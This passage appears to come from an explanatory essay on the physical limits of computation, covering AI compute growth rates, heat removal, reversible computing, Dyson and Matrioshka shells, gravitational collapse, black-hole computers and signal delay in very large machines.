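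The three parts add up to 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with energy from the whole Sun. Unlimited matter would lift only the production limit, since a machine with endless fuel could use more energy than one star produces. It would not make software more efficient or reduce the heat released by erasing a bit.

### About three decades at the present rate

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and software efficiency threefold. These factors multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10 because every factor is uncertain.

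Tenfold growth uses up one order of magnitude a year, so the budget of 32 orders would last 32 years and the Earth-based budget 23. The separate parts would run out at different times:

| Source of growth | Present growth per year | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Years until used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3-fold | 12 | 25 |
| Chips | 1.5-fold | 6 | 34 |
| Production, on Earth | 2.5-fold | 5 | 13 |
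| Production, around the Sun | 2.5-fold | 14 | 35 |

This comparison assumes that computing per joule grows as fast as computing per dollar. If energy efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI found, the 6 orders of magnitude from chips would take 41 years instead of 34.

The rate of software progress matters more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the computation needed for a given performance halves every 6 to 8 months, which is close to the threefold rate. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold a year, at which 12 orders of magnitude would last only 15 years. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed, and at that rate the 12 orders of magnitude would last 59 years.

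Even a machine with a very high limit can't keep growing tenfold a year for long. If the true limit were a thousand times higher than estimated, the machine would reach it only three years later, so errors in the estimates make little difference.

Production is unlikely to keep growing at the present pace until it reaches the Sun's full output. If it grew 2.5-fold every year, 60 per cent of all the equipment would have to be built in the final year. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually slows well before it reaches a limit, so three decades is better read as a minimum, assuming growth never exceeds today's rate, than as a forecast. Growth could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research, and production would then reach the limit sooner.

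### Does energy make superintelligence unlikely?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argued that energy needs would stop AI long before it reached any of these limits. Computers use orders of magnitude more energy than brains for the same work, and a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population, since human progress depends on many people working together. They multiplied these two factors and estimated that such a system would need orders of magnitude more energy than a highly industrialised country has available. They concluded that superintelligence was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer designs, and that energy was a serious barrier even to human-level AI.

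The result depends heavily on how much computing a brain does and how many brains the machine must outdo. If a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, as Forethought assumes, then over thirty years a brain performs about 10^15 a second. At the H100's efficiency that would take about 700 watts, 35 times the brain's 20 watts. The standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence is roughly to do the work of 30,000 experts in a tenth of the time. Matching the experts at their own speed would take 21 megawatts, and working ten times as fast would take 210 megawatts, which one large data centre can supply.

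Matching all eight billion people would take 5.6 × 10^12 watts, more than the world's electricity supply. If a brain does a thousand times more computing than Forethought assumes, even the 30,000 fast experts would need 210 gigawatts, more than almost any country uses. Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion therefore follows only if the machine has to replace a very large population or reproduce brains in great detail. A machine that solves problems differently from a brain may not need to do either.

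Progress since 2023 has weakened the case for a barrier at or below the human level. AI systems running on ordinary chips have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time. They have also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to Genewein and colleagues. These systems do not outperform tens of thousands of experts at virtually everything, but their results are hard to reconcile with such a barrier. Efficiency has also improved. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and software threefold, so the energy needed for a fixed task falls about fourfold a year, or more than seventyfold in three years.

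Stiefel and Coggan were right that more capable AI would use much more energy. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train the leading models has been doubling every year, because demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency. A machine with unlimited fuel could keep meeting that demand, but any energy it didn't recycle would turn into heat.

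## Getting heat out of a growing machine

Unlimited matter makes the heat problem worse. If a ball-shaped machine becomes ten times as wide, it has a thousand times the volume producing heat but only a hundred times the surface to release it, so every square metre must pass ten times as much. Power from outside must cross the same surface, unless the machine carries its fuel inside. In either case the machine must get rid of its heat, or its temperature will rise until errors ruin the computation or the parts melt.

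Folding the surface helps less with cooling than it seems to, because heat that leaves a deep groove still has to cross the groove's mouth. Earley therefore measures the area *A* of the tightest wrapping without hollows that fits around the whole machine. If the cooling system can carry at most *φ* watts through each square metre of this wrapping, the machine can give off at most *φA* watts.

Long radiators help because they enlarge the surface that encloses the whole machine. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) imagines a planet-sized computer with pipes connecting its surface to a ring of radiator sails in orbit.

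A machine with unlimited matter could also raise *φ* by taking in cold matter and expelling it hot. Water flowing at 10 metres per second and warming by 50 degrees carries about 2 billion watts through each square metre of pipe, over four million times what a surface at room temperature radiates. But the flow through each square metre is still limited, so a big enough machine runs into the same problem. Pumping also takes energy, and Robert Bradbury, a writer on future technology, objected in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999) that a solid computer the size of Jupiter would waste most of its energy moving coolant.

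### How speed grows with size

If each operation erases one bit, Landauer's limit allows the machine at most *φA*/(*kT* ln 2) operations per second, so its maximum sustained speed is proportional to its surface area. In a large machine, most of the interior can't compute at full speed, but it can store data if doing so gives off almost no heat.

By the law described earlier, a reversible machine in warm surroundings produces at least *ην*²/*z* of entropy per second, where *ν* is its speed and *z* is either the rate of error checks or the number of separate parts. Turned round, this gives

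*ν* ≤ √(entropy removed per second × *z*/*η*).

The entropy leaves through the surface, so the most the machine can remove is proportional to the surface area *A*. At a fixed density, *z* can grow in proportion to the volume *V*. The speed can therefore grow as √(*AV*), or as *r*^(5/2) for a ball of radius *r*. Frank found this law for adiabatic machines, and Earley later showed that no other design in contact with warm surroundings can exceed it.

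Suppose the radius becomes 100 times larger, so that the machine contains a million times as much matter:

| Kind of machine | Speed grows as | Total speed | Speed per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | *A*, or *r*² | 10^4 times | 1/100 |
| Reversible | √(*AV*), or *r*^(5/2) | 10^5 times | 1/10 |
| Any, if heat did not matter | *V*, or *r*³ | 10^6 times | unchanged |

The reversible machine has a million times as many processors, but each runs at a tenth of its former speed.

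In one of Earley's examples, a ball with a radius of one metre contains reversible molecular computers 10 nanometres across. Each takes one step per second, forwards or backwards. The ball's surface can shed 500 watts per square metre, so each computer can make about 0.4 steps of net progress per second. At 300 kelvin, the whole ball performs 1.8 × 10^24 operations per second, slightly fewer than the 2.2 × 10^24 bits that an irreversible machine with the same surface could erase. At a radius of 100 metres, the reversible machine is about eight times faster than the irreversible one, but each of its computers makes only 0.04 steps of net progress per second.

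Under both laws, each extra tonne adds less speed than the one before, but heat alone sets no maximum speed. Doubling the matter in a ball makes an irreversible machine 59 per cent faster and a reversible one 78 per cent faster, whatever its size, until its mass is so great that gravity interferes.

A machine with plenty of space could also avoid the slowdown by spreading out. If the million-fold increase in matter formed a flat sheet of fixed thickness, its surface would also grow a million-fold, and every processor could keep its original speed. Signals would take longer to cross the sheet than the ball, however, because the sheet would be a thousand times wider than before and the ball only a hundred times wider.

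### Faults and messages inside the machine

The reversible machine's advantage depends on how often its parts fail for reasons unrelated to the computation. External damage arrives through the surface, so it grows no faster than the machine's ability to remove heat, but radioactive decay and random damage inside the machine grow with its volume. Earley concedes that, beyond some size, such faults would limit even a reversible machine to a speed proportional to its surface area.

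That size depends strongly on the fault rate. Sandberg uses one fault per bit every million seconds, or about 12 days, as an illustration. If a ball holds 10^24 bits per cubic metre, the density of the molecular computers above, correcting those faults at 300 kelvin releases at least 2.9 milliwatts per cubic metre. If its surface sheds 500 watts per square metre, heat from correcting faults would use all of the cooling capacity at a radius of about 500 kilometres. If faults were a thousand times rarer, the radius could be a thousand times larger.

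Communication is a more immediate difficulty. A gently driven reversible processor wanders backwards and forwards through its computation, so when it reaches the point where it should exchange data with another, it will probably move away again before the other arrives. Waiting there would produce heat, because it would erase the information about how long the processor had been waiting. In Earley's analysis, if each processor makes net progress at a fraction *b* of its top speed, both are at the exchange point together only about *b*² of the time.

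When the radius grows 100-fold, *b* falls to a tenth of its former value, so each processor takes part in exchanges at a hundredth of its former rate. With a million times as many processors, the total rate of exchanges rises only 10^4-fold, which is no better than in an irreversible machine. Work that needs constant communication would therefore gain nothing from reversibility at large sizes.

Earley suggests letting only a few processors communicate at a time and giving them a larger share of the free energy, so that their computations progress more steadily. Another option is a quantum machine that leaves much of its volume idle and runs fewer processors at full speed, using frequent checks to suppress errors. But each part would have to be thermally isolated, or all the parts checked as a single unit, and Earley later judged both unlikely in practice.

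### Hot radiators and cold ones

In empty space, a machine that doesn't throw out matter can lose heat only by radiating it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfectly black surface at temperature *T* in kelvin radiates *σT*⁴ watts per square metre, where *σ* is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 kelvin, this is 459 watts per square metre.

The surface of a ball that produces *p* watts per cubic metre therefore reaches temperature *T* when the ball's radius is 3*σT*⁴/*p*. A tightly packed rack of AI chips gives off roughly 100,000 watts per cubic metre. If radiation were the only cooling, a ball of such racks with a radius of only 1.7 metres would have a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvin. Sandberg takes about 1,000 kelvin as the highest temperature that a computer made of ordinary molecules could withstand.

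Erasing a bit costs more energy at a higher temperature, but the surface also gets rid of much more energy. Dividing *σT*⁴ by *kT* ln 2 gives the number of erasures per second that a square metre can support:

*σT*³/(*k* ln 2).

| Radiator temperature | Heat radiated per square metre | Erasures per second per square metre | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 K | 0.046 W | 1.6 × 10^20 | 3.5 × 10^21 |
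| 300 K | 459 W | 1.6 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| 1,000 K | 56,700 W | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^20 |

Doubling a machine's temperature lets it erase bits eight times as fast with the same surface area, but only half as many per joule. A machine short of energy should therefore run cold, but a compact machine with unlimited fuel is limited by its surface area and should run hot.

A refrigerator can keep the processors colder than the radiators, although this doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase information, because the refrigerator also uses energy. Large machines made from superconducting parts would need refrigeration, because a square metre at 4.2 kelvin radiates less than 20 microwatts. The microwave radiation left over from the big bang also prevents any surface from cooling below about 2.7 kelvin by radiation alone.

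### A shell around the Sun

A machine that runs on the light of one star has a fixed energy supply, so extra matter is most useful for making it larger and colder. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors. A solid shell would be unstable, so a real version would be a swarm of satellites, but assuming a shell simplifies the arithmetic.

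At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre of a shell receives about 1,360 watts. In a steady state, the outside of the shell must radiate the same amount, which requires a temperature of 394 kelvin. (The Earth is cooler partly because it absorbs sunlight on one side but radiates heat from its whole surface.) Dividing the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts by *kT* ln 2 at 394 kelvin gives 1.0 × 10^47 erasures per second.

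Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, raises the limit because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than the simple division implies, then lowers it by about 7 per cent because some of the outgoing entropy arrived with the sunlight. The corrected limit is 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) also gives about 10^47, for a somewhat cooler structure at 290 kelvin. A shell that computed reversibly could perform many more operations than this, as long as its erasures stayed within the limit.

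Wright's earlier paper *Dyson Spheres* (2020) points out that a larger shell can turn more of the starlight into useful work and needs less energy per erasure. An ideal shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun can already turn 93 per cent of the light into work, so making it larger improves that share very little. The energy per erasure keeps falling, but slowly, because the shell's temperature falls in inverse proportion to the square root of its radius. A shell four times as wide needs sixteen times the material but performs only about twice as many erasures, and doubling the material increases the number of erasures by about 19 per cent.

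Wright concludes that real builders would probably prefer small, hot shells because they would have better uses for the material. A builder with very little matter should put it almost as close to the star as it can survive. A builder with unlimited matter has no need to save material, but the star's light still limits the gain from a larger shell. Sandberg calculated that the best shell around the Sun would have a temperature of about 6 kelvin, twice the figure he used for the background radiation, and a radius of 629 light-hours, more than 4,500 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. By Sandberg's formula, such a shell could perform about 3.5 × 10^48 erasures per second, although the paper gives 1.2 × 10^50, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The shell would need about 20 million times the surface area of a shell at the Earth's distance to perform roughly 30 times as many erasures.

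### Bradbury's nested shells

Bradbury proposed nesting several shells and named the design a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on sunlight, and every other shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Each uses materials suited to its temperature. Bradbury guessed that a single shell would use about 30 per cent of a star's energy and that nesting could raise this to 80 or 90 per cent. In an example from *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), an inner swarm gives off its heat at about 300 kelvin, and a second swarm uses that heat and releases it at perhaps 100 kelvin.

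Wright found that nesting gains nothing if the computers already work at Landauer's limit. An ideal shell that takes in radiation at temperature *T*₁ and gives it off at *T*₂ can perform erasures in proportion to 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁. The Sun's surface is at about 5,770 kelvin. With one shell at 1,000 kelvin and another at 394 kelvin, the total is proportional to

(1/1,000 − 1/5,770) + (1/394 − 1/1,000).

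The two terms for 1,000 kelvin cancel, so the two shells together can do exactly as much as the outer shell could alone. This assumes optical devices that stop the outer shell from shining back on the inner one. Wright found that inner shells can even reduce the total if the engines that power the computers fall short of the ideal.

The result is different for computers that use much more energy per operation than Landauer's limit, as all present ones do. If an operation takes the same amount of energy at any temperature, each shell can reuse most of the energy from the shell inside it. For a star at 6,000 kelvin, Wright considers five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin. Together they do work at 3.6 times the star's power, compared with about 1.0 times for a single shell at 10 kelvin. The total can exceed the star's power without creating energy. Work done inside a shell turns into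 heat, and the next shell can use that heat because it has somewhere colder to send it.

Nesting therefore compensates for inefficient computers, and its benefit shrinks as they improve. The 10-kelvin shell would also need a radius more than 1,500 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The outermost surface still limits how much entropy the whole system can get rid of.

### Would growing computation overheat the Earth?

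In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that heat will become the main obstacle to AI's growth within decades if computation keeps growing exponentially. They treat waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so enough computation would make the planet dangerously hot. They also warn that ecosystems under stress can fail suddenly rather than gradually.

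Their timescale is plausible if energy use keeps growing at its recent pace. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, adding 1 per cent to that, or 1.2 × 10^15 watts, would warm the planet by about 0.6 degrees, before feedbacks such as extra water vapour increased the warming. The power needed to train the leading models has been doubling every year. If the power used by AI chips did the same from its early-2025 level of 3 to 10 gigawatts, it would reach 1.2 × 10^15 watts in 17 to 19 years.

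But a limit on heat limits computation only if the heat per operation stays the same. At Landauer's limit, even irreversible chips could use those 1.2 × 10^15 watts to do hundreds of billions of times as much computing as all AI chips did in 2025. By Earley's law, the speed of reversible machines grows as the square root of the product of heat and matter, rather than in proportion to heat, so four times as much hardware can do twice the computing with no extra heat. A thousandfold increase would take a million times as much hardware, which unlimited matter could supply until faults inside the machines became too frequent.

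The amount of heat added to the Earth also depends on the energy source. Zhu and Zhu exempt solar and wind power, because sunlight used to run a computer would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. This holds as long as solar panels don't absorb much more light than the ground they cover. Fossil and nuclear fuels add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

Zhu and Zhu also hope that AI will prevent more heat than it produces, for instance by planning better routes for the more than 40,000 large ships at sea. Such savings can't offset the heat from computing for long. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so even eliminating all of that use would offset less than 2 per cent of the extra heat in the example above.

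The argument also applies only to machines on the Earth, and Zhu and Zhu propose moving data centres into space. A one-gigawatt data centre there would need about 1.1 square kilometres of flat radiators at 300 kelvin, radiating from both sides. Rocket launches release heat too, so each data centre would have to run long enough to spare the Earth at least as much heat as its launch produced. A machine built from material already in space would have no launch heat to offset, and it could keep adding radiators without warming the Earth.

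## How gravity and signal delay limit one very large machine

Gravity limits how much matter a machine can hold in one place, however well it is cooled. As more matter accumulates, gravity first crushes the machine's parts and eventually turns the whole machine into a black hole. Spreading the matter out avoids this, but signals then take longer to cross the machine.

### The radius at which a machine collapses

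A mass *M* becomes a black hole if it fits inside a radius of 2*GM*/*c*², called the Schwarzschild radius, where *G* is the gravitational constant. A ball of radius *R* and constant density *ρ* has a mass of 4π*ρR*³/3. Its own radius equals the Schwarzschild radius for that mass when

*R* = *c*√(3/8π*Gρ*).

At the density of water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, this comes to 4.0 × 10^11 metres, or 2.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

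The ball would actually collapse slightly sooner. As Earley explains, the pressure at its centre becomes infinite when its radius is still 9/8 of the Schwarzschild radius. This changes the limit to

*R* = *c*/√(3π*Gρ*),

which is about 2.5 times the Earth–Sun distance for water. A ball of that size would have the mass of 114 million Suns.

No ordinary material could stay at the density of water in such a ball, because gravity would compress it. Sandberg estimated the pressure at which the bonds between carbon atoms fail and found that a solid diamond ball would give way at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, one and a half times the radius of the Earth. An equally strong material with half the density could form a ball twice as wide and four times as massive.

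A ball of hydrogen ignites and becomes a star at about 8 per cent of the Sun's mass. Cold carbon can support itself against gravity up to about 1.4 times the Sun's mass, though only with its atoms crushed together. Matter as dense as an atomic nucleus can support itself up to perhaps two or three times the Sun's mass. Anything heavier collapses into a black hole unless something else supports it.

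Sandberg suggests several other supports. A machine could spin, or streams of fast magnetic pellets could push its outer parts upwards. It could also carry an electric charge, so that its parts repel each other. Removing about 540 million of the roughly 3 × 10^26 electrons in each kilogram would cancel gravity. But the charged machine would attract opposite charges from space, and very strong electric fields would pull its components apart. The simplest solution is to divide the machine into many small bodies that orbit one another, as in a Dyson swarm.

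Even a swarm collapses if too much mass lies within a given radius. The largest mass that avoids collapse is proportional to the radius, so a machine ten times as wide can have only ten times the mass, and its average density must be a hundred times lower. A machine with a radius of one light-year could have the mass of nearly three trillion Suns, but its average density would have to be about a millionth that of air.

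### How speed grows beyond that radius

Gravity changes how a machine's speed grows with its size. The speed of a reversible machine is limited by the square root of the product of its heat removal rate and its mass. Heat removal grows with surface area, as *R*². Below the collapse radius, mass can grow as *R*³, which gives the *R*^(5/2) law. Beyond that radius, mass can grow only as *R*, and Earley finds that speed then grows as *R*^(3/2).

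In this range, the machine's surface grows faster than its mass, so each kilogram gets more cooling. The processors can therefore run faster as the machine grows, until they reach their top speed. After that, more cooling doesn't help, and the machine's total speed grows only in proportion to its mass, which is proportional to *R*. The total speed of an irreversible machine also ends up proportional to *R*.

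The table shows what happens to a reversible machine in each range when its radius becomes 100 times larger:

| Range | Mass | Total speed | Speed per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the collapse radius | 10^6 times | 10^5 times | 1/10 |
| Beyond it, limited by heat | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| Beyond it, processors at top speed | 100 times | 100 times | unchanged |

For the molecular computers described earlier, which take one step per second, the last range would begin at a radius of roughly 80 million light-years. Processors with a higher top speed would reach it at an even larger radius.

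These laws assume that faults inside the machine are rare. When each bit had one fault every 12 days, the heat from correcting them exceeded the cooling capacity at a radius of about 500 kilometres. For the machine to reach the collapse radius for water, each bit would have to go about 23,000 years between faults.

None of the three ranges has a maximum speed, so gravity doesn't rule out open-ended growth for a machine that can keep spreading out. If the machine is confined to a fixed region, gravity eventually stops its growth, however much matter is available.

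### Slower time and the hollow shell

Clocks run more slowly in strong gravity. A machine close to collapse would run at normal speed by its own clocks, but distant users would see it running slowly. Earley calculates that, seen from outside, a solid ball at the point of collapse would run at 17 per cent of its normal speed on average, and time at its centre would appear to stand still.

A hollow shell does better because it has no material deep inside, where time runs slowest. At the same limit, a thin shell would run at a third of its normal speed. Earley therefore recommends that machines beyond the collapse radius put their matter in the thinnest possible shell, much like a Dyson sphere.

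The slowdown also means that the heaviest possible machine isn't the fastest. By Earley's formulas, a thin shell runs at 33 per cent of its normal speed at the maximum mass, and at 58 per cent with three quarters of that mass. If its processors are at top speed, the lighter shell does 30 per cent more work for outside users than a shell of the same radius at the maximum mass. If heat is the limit, the best mass is only nine sixteenths of the maximum. Adding matter beyond these points makes the machine slower for outside users.

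Earley doesn't solve the problem of holding up such a shell. Computers orbiting in a swarm wouldn't need support, but so close to collapse they would have to move at a large fraction of the speed of light, which would slow their clocks further.

### Black holes as computers

If a machine has so much matter that it collapses into a black hole, it might still be able to compute. Lloyd considered shrinking his one-kilogram laptop to its Schwarzschild radius, about 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. It would compute at the same speed, because that depends only on its energy, but its memory would fall from about 10^31 bits to 3.8 × 10^16.

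The black hole has the advantage that its parts are close together. In the ordinary laptop, a signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip. In the black hole, the two times are roughly equal, so every bit can in effect influence every other during a single operation. This would suit a calculation in which each step depends on the last.

Lloyd's machine works only if black holes don't destroy information. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes lose energy by giving off radiation, and Lloyd supposes that this radiation contains scrambled information about whatever fell in. A programmer would encode the problem in the matter that forms the hole, let the unknown physics at its surface process the data, and work out the answer from subtle correlations in the radiation.

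Lloyd conceded that only a theory of quantum gravity could settle whether this is possible even in principle. Even if it is, a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for at most 10^32 operations, and its output would arrive as an explosion equal to about 21 million tonnes of TNT. Nobody knows how to make a black hole run a chosen program.

A black hole's memory grows as the square of its mass, and its lifetime as the cube. A black hole with the mass of the Sun could hold about 1.5 × 10^77 bits, but each bit would change only about 7,000 times a second, far more slowly than in a present-day chip. The hole would take more than 10^64 years to evaporate, and reading the answer might require collecting most of the radiation first.

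Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, argue that every sufficiently advanced civilisation will end up using black holes, because nothing else of the same size can store as much quantum information. They recognise that reading this information is slow. The minimum time to read a bit is *ħ* divided by the energy difference between its two states, so a bit that takes less energy to store takes longer to read. They therefore expect civilisations to make many microscopic holes instead of a few large ones. Dividing one hole into a thousand equal parts would reduce the total memory a thousandfold but the lifetime a billionfold. The small holes would be very hot, and the paper suggests looking for the neutrinos these would emit.

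The argument for using black holes as memory is about how much they can store for their size, which is not the main concern of a builder with plenty of space. Ordinary matter that stored one bit per atom would hold about 10^25 bits per kilogram. A black hole holds more than that per kilogram only if its mass exceeds about 260,000 tonnes, so the small holes that could be read quickly would store less per kilogram than ordinary matter. Using black holes as memory also depends on the unproven ability to read their radiation.

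A black hole might serve as a place to dump heat. Sandberg credits Wei Dai with the idea of building a shell around a large one. A hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of only about 6 × 10^-8 kelvin, far below the 2.7 kelvin of empty space, so radiators facing it could run colder and erase each bit with less energy. But they would shed heat so slowly that, at the hole's own temperature, a square metre of radiator could support only about one erasure every eight days.

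*Black Holes* (2011) also mentions proposals to use rotating black holes as hypercomputers, machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. A computer outside the hole would work on a problem forever, and a traveller falling in could, in theory, receive the result within a finite time. But the computer would need unlimited time and energy, and the traveller could never report the answer to anyone outside.

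### How long signals take

Signal delay becomes a problem even for machines far too small to collapse under their own gravity. The table compares the time light takes to cross a machine with the clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 chip, about half a billionth of a second, and with the picosecond (trillionth of a second) steps that Sandberg assumes for future processors.

| Size of machine | Time for light to cross | H100 clock cycles | Picosecond steps |
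|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 0.042 seconds | 80 million | 4 × 10^10 |
| Jupiter | 0.47 seconds | 900 million | 5 × 10^11 |
| The Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 1.9 trillion | 10^15 |
| A ball of water about to collapse | 42 minutes | 4.8 trillion | 2.5 × 10^15 |

Making the processors faster doesn't shorten these delays. It only means that each processor can do more while it waits.

How much signal delay matters depends on the calculation. Suppose a calculation has a million rounds, each of which can start only after a signal has crossed the whole machine. In a machine ten centimetres wide, the signals take a third of a millisecond in total. In one the size of the Earth they take 12 hours, and in one the size of the Earth's orbit they take 32 years. If the calculation instead consists of a million independent tasks, such as testing a million possible drugs in simulation, the machine can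 do them all at once and wait for only one set of messages.

Lloyd likewise writes that a compact computer, or one with its energy concentrated in a few places, suits work that must happen in sequence, while a large one with evenly spread energy suits work that can happen in parallel.

But a compact machine is harder to cool, so the best size for the machine depends on the job. Suppose each round of a job takes 10^30 operations that each erase one bit, after which the parts must share their results. If the machine is a ball that sheds 500 watts per square metre at 300 kelvin, the best radius is about 51 kilometres, and a round takes about half a millisecond. At a tenth of that radius, a round would take 17 milliseconds because the machine couldn't shed heat fast enough, and at ten times the radius it would take 3.4 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for signals.

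The larger machine could match the best time by using only a small part of itself, but the extra matter can't shorten that time. If each round took a thousand times as many operations, the best radius would be only ten times larger, and each round would take ten times as long. Unlimited matter therefore speeds up a job only to the extent that the work can run in parallel.

Wormholes, hypothetical shortcuts through space, would remove this limit. Sandberg notes that keeping a wormhole open for signals would require negative energy, and that it is uncertain whether anyone could build one.

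### Sandberg's designs

Sandberg sketched three enormous computers to see how these limits combine. The first, Zeus, is a "Jupiter brain", a nickname for a planet-sized computer. It is a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A shield protects it from radiation, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply its power. Its processing units take one picosecond per step and are 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in that time, so a signal can cross a unit before its next step begins.

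Nearly all of Zeus's volume is wiring. Each processing unit has about 100 links, mostly to its neighbours, but one link in a hundred runs to a distant part of the machine. These long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the units. The units form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and the links fill the interior.

Larger machines need more wiring per unit. If units filled the ball at a fixed density, their number would grow as *r*³. The average length of a long link grows as *r*, so the wiring would need a volume proportional to *r*⁴, but the ball's volume grows only as *r*³. If each unit keeps the same number of long links, and the links stay equally thick, the number of units can therefore grow only as *r*². Heat limits irreversible machines to the same *r*² growth, but the wiring limit comes from geometry and would apply even if the machine produced no heat. Sending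 more data through each link would raise the limit, but it would still grow as *r*².

Sandberg's figure of 10^49 operations per second for Zeus is too high. It assumes 5 × 10^37 units, but a layer of that thickness has room for only about 5 × 10^28, apparently because of a mistake in converting cubic kilometres to cubic metres. The corrected speed is about 5 × 10^40 operations per second. Even this may be too high, because at 4 kelvin Zeus can radiate only 10^10 watts, enough for 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second. Fewer than one operation in 190 million could therefore erase a bit, and all other losses would have to stay below 2 × 10^-31 joules per operation.

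The second design, Uranos, is a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It has far more energy and surface area than Zeus and can erase 7.9 × 10^45 bits per second, about 30 trillion times as many. But a message between two of its parts takes 11 minutes on average. Sandberg suggests combining the designs, with the swarm doing the computing and cold bodies like Zeus orbiting outside it as archives.

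Chronos, the third design, is a ball of matter denser than an atomic nucleus, with a radius of 100 kilometres and about 250,000 times the mass of the Sun. Sandberg relies on rapid rotation to hold it up. This can't work, because the Schwarzschild radius of that mass is about 740,000 kilometres. A ball this small would have to spin thousands of times faster than light to avoid becoming a black hole, according to Sandberg's formula for rotating bodies.

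A neutron star, about 20 kilometres across, is the largest such machine that could support itself. Sandberg estimates that it could hold at most about 10^60 bits. Its small size wouldn't make it more unified, because nuclear processes are very fast. If its parts changed state every 4 × 10^-24 seconds, they could take more than 10^19 steps while light crossed the star.

### What sharing costs a reversible machine

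Signal delay affects every kind of computer. Reversible computers have an additional overhead when their processors cooperate. The size of this overhead depends on *b*, the fraction of a processor's steps that count as net progress.

A processor working alone needs about 1/*b* steps for each step of progress, while two processors need about 1/*b*² steps to exchange data. Earley shows that if *d* processors must all meet at once, the time grows as 1/*b*^*d*, so meeting in pairs is much faster.

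A processor that arrives early for a meeting can't sit idle without producing heat, so Earley also considered having it count up while it waits, then back down to zero after the meeting. This never blocks either processor, but it is slower than letting the early one wander away and return.

Shared memory causes a similar problem. Small processors would need to borrow memory from a common pool and return it later. Earley found that each withdrawal makes the next one harder, much as a balanced chemical reaction shifts to replace a chemical that is removed. In the simplest scheme, a weakly driven processor can use at most a fraction 2*b* of the pool before this resistance stops it. A better scheme makes the whole pool available but takes about 1/*b*^(3/2) steps. A central store is worse than either scheme because processors have to travel across the machine to reach it.

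The table compares these times, counting one step in a hundred as progress. It leaves out constant factors that depend on the design.

| Task | Steps needed | When *b* = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step of independent work | 1/*b* | 100 |
| Borrowing memory from a shared pool | 1/*b*^(3/2) | 1,000 |
| Exchanging data with another processor | 1/*b*² | 10,000 |
| Fetching something from a central store | 1/*b*³ | 1,000,000 |

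Earley proved the result for exchanges but only conjectured that no better scheme for sharing memory exists. A better scheme might therefore reduce the overhead of sharing memory.

Earley's remedy is to give a small group of processors extra free energy, so that they can exchange data as quickly as the others work alone. The group can grow as √(*AV*), like the machine's total speed. If the radius grows 100-fold, the number of processors grows a million-fold but the group only 100,000-fold, so the proportion that can communicate at any one time shrinks.

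Earley also suggests running a quantum machine as a single processor that switches between programs, as an ordinary computer does when it runs several at once. The programs would then never have to wait for one another. But the data would still be spread across the machine, and a step that combined data from opposite sides would have to wait at least as long as light takes to cross it.

### One mind or a society

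The human brain gives some idea of how much delay a mind can tolerate. Signals in the brain travel at about 100 metres per second, so they cross ten centimetres in about a millisecond, roughly the time a nerve cell takes to fire. The mind as a whole takes a few hundred milliseconds to act. Sandberg calculates that a mind like ours, thinking at our speed, could span at most about 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down, and that one thinking a million times faster could span only 30 metres.

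If a machine kept that speed but grew larger, its parts would have to wait longer for each other's signals. At a million times human speed, a message crossing a machine the size of the Earth would take the equivalent of 12 hours for a human. Crossing one the size of Jupiter would take the equivalent of more than five days, and crossing one as wide as the Earth's orbit, 32 years. The parts could still cooperate by exchanging messages, but they would work more independently than the two halves of a brain.

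The machine's parts also couldn't stay up to date with each other by sharing everything they knew. By Sandberg's estimates, a cubic metre of dense molecular memory could hold 5 × 10^27 bits. Sending all of it by light would take at least 36 days with a one-watt transmitter and two one-square-metre antennas a metre apart. Parts that kept learning different things would gradually develop different beliefs, and perhaps different goals.

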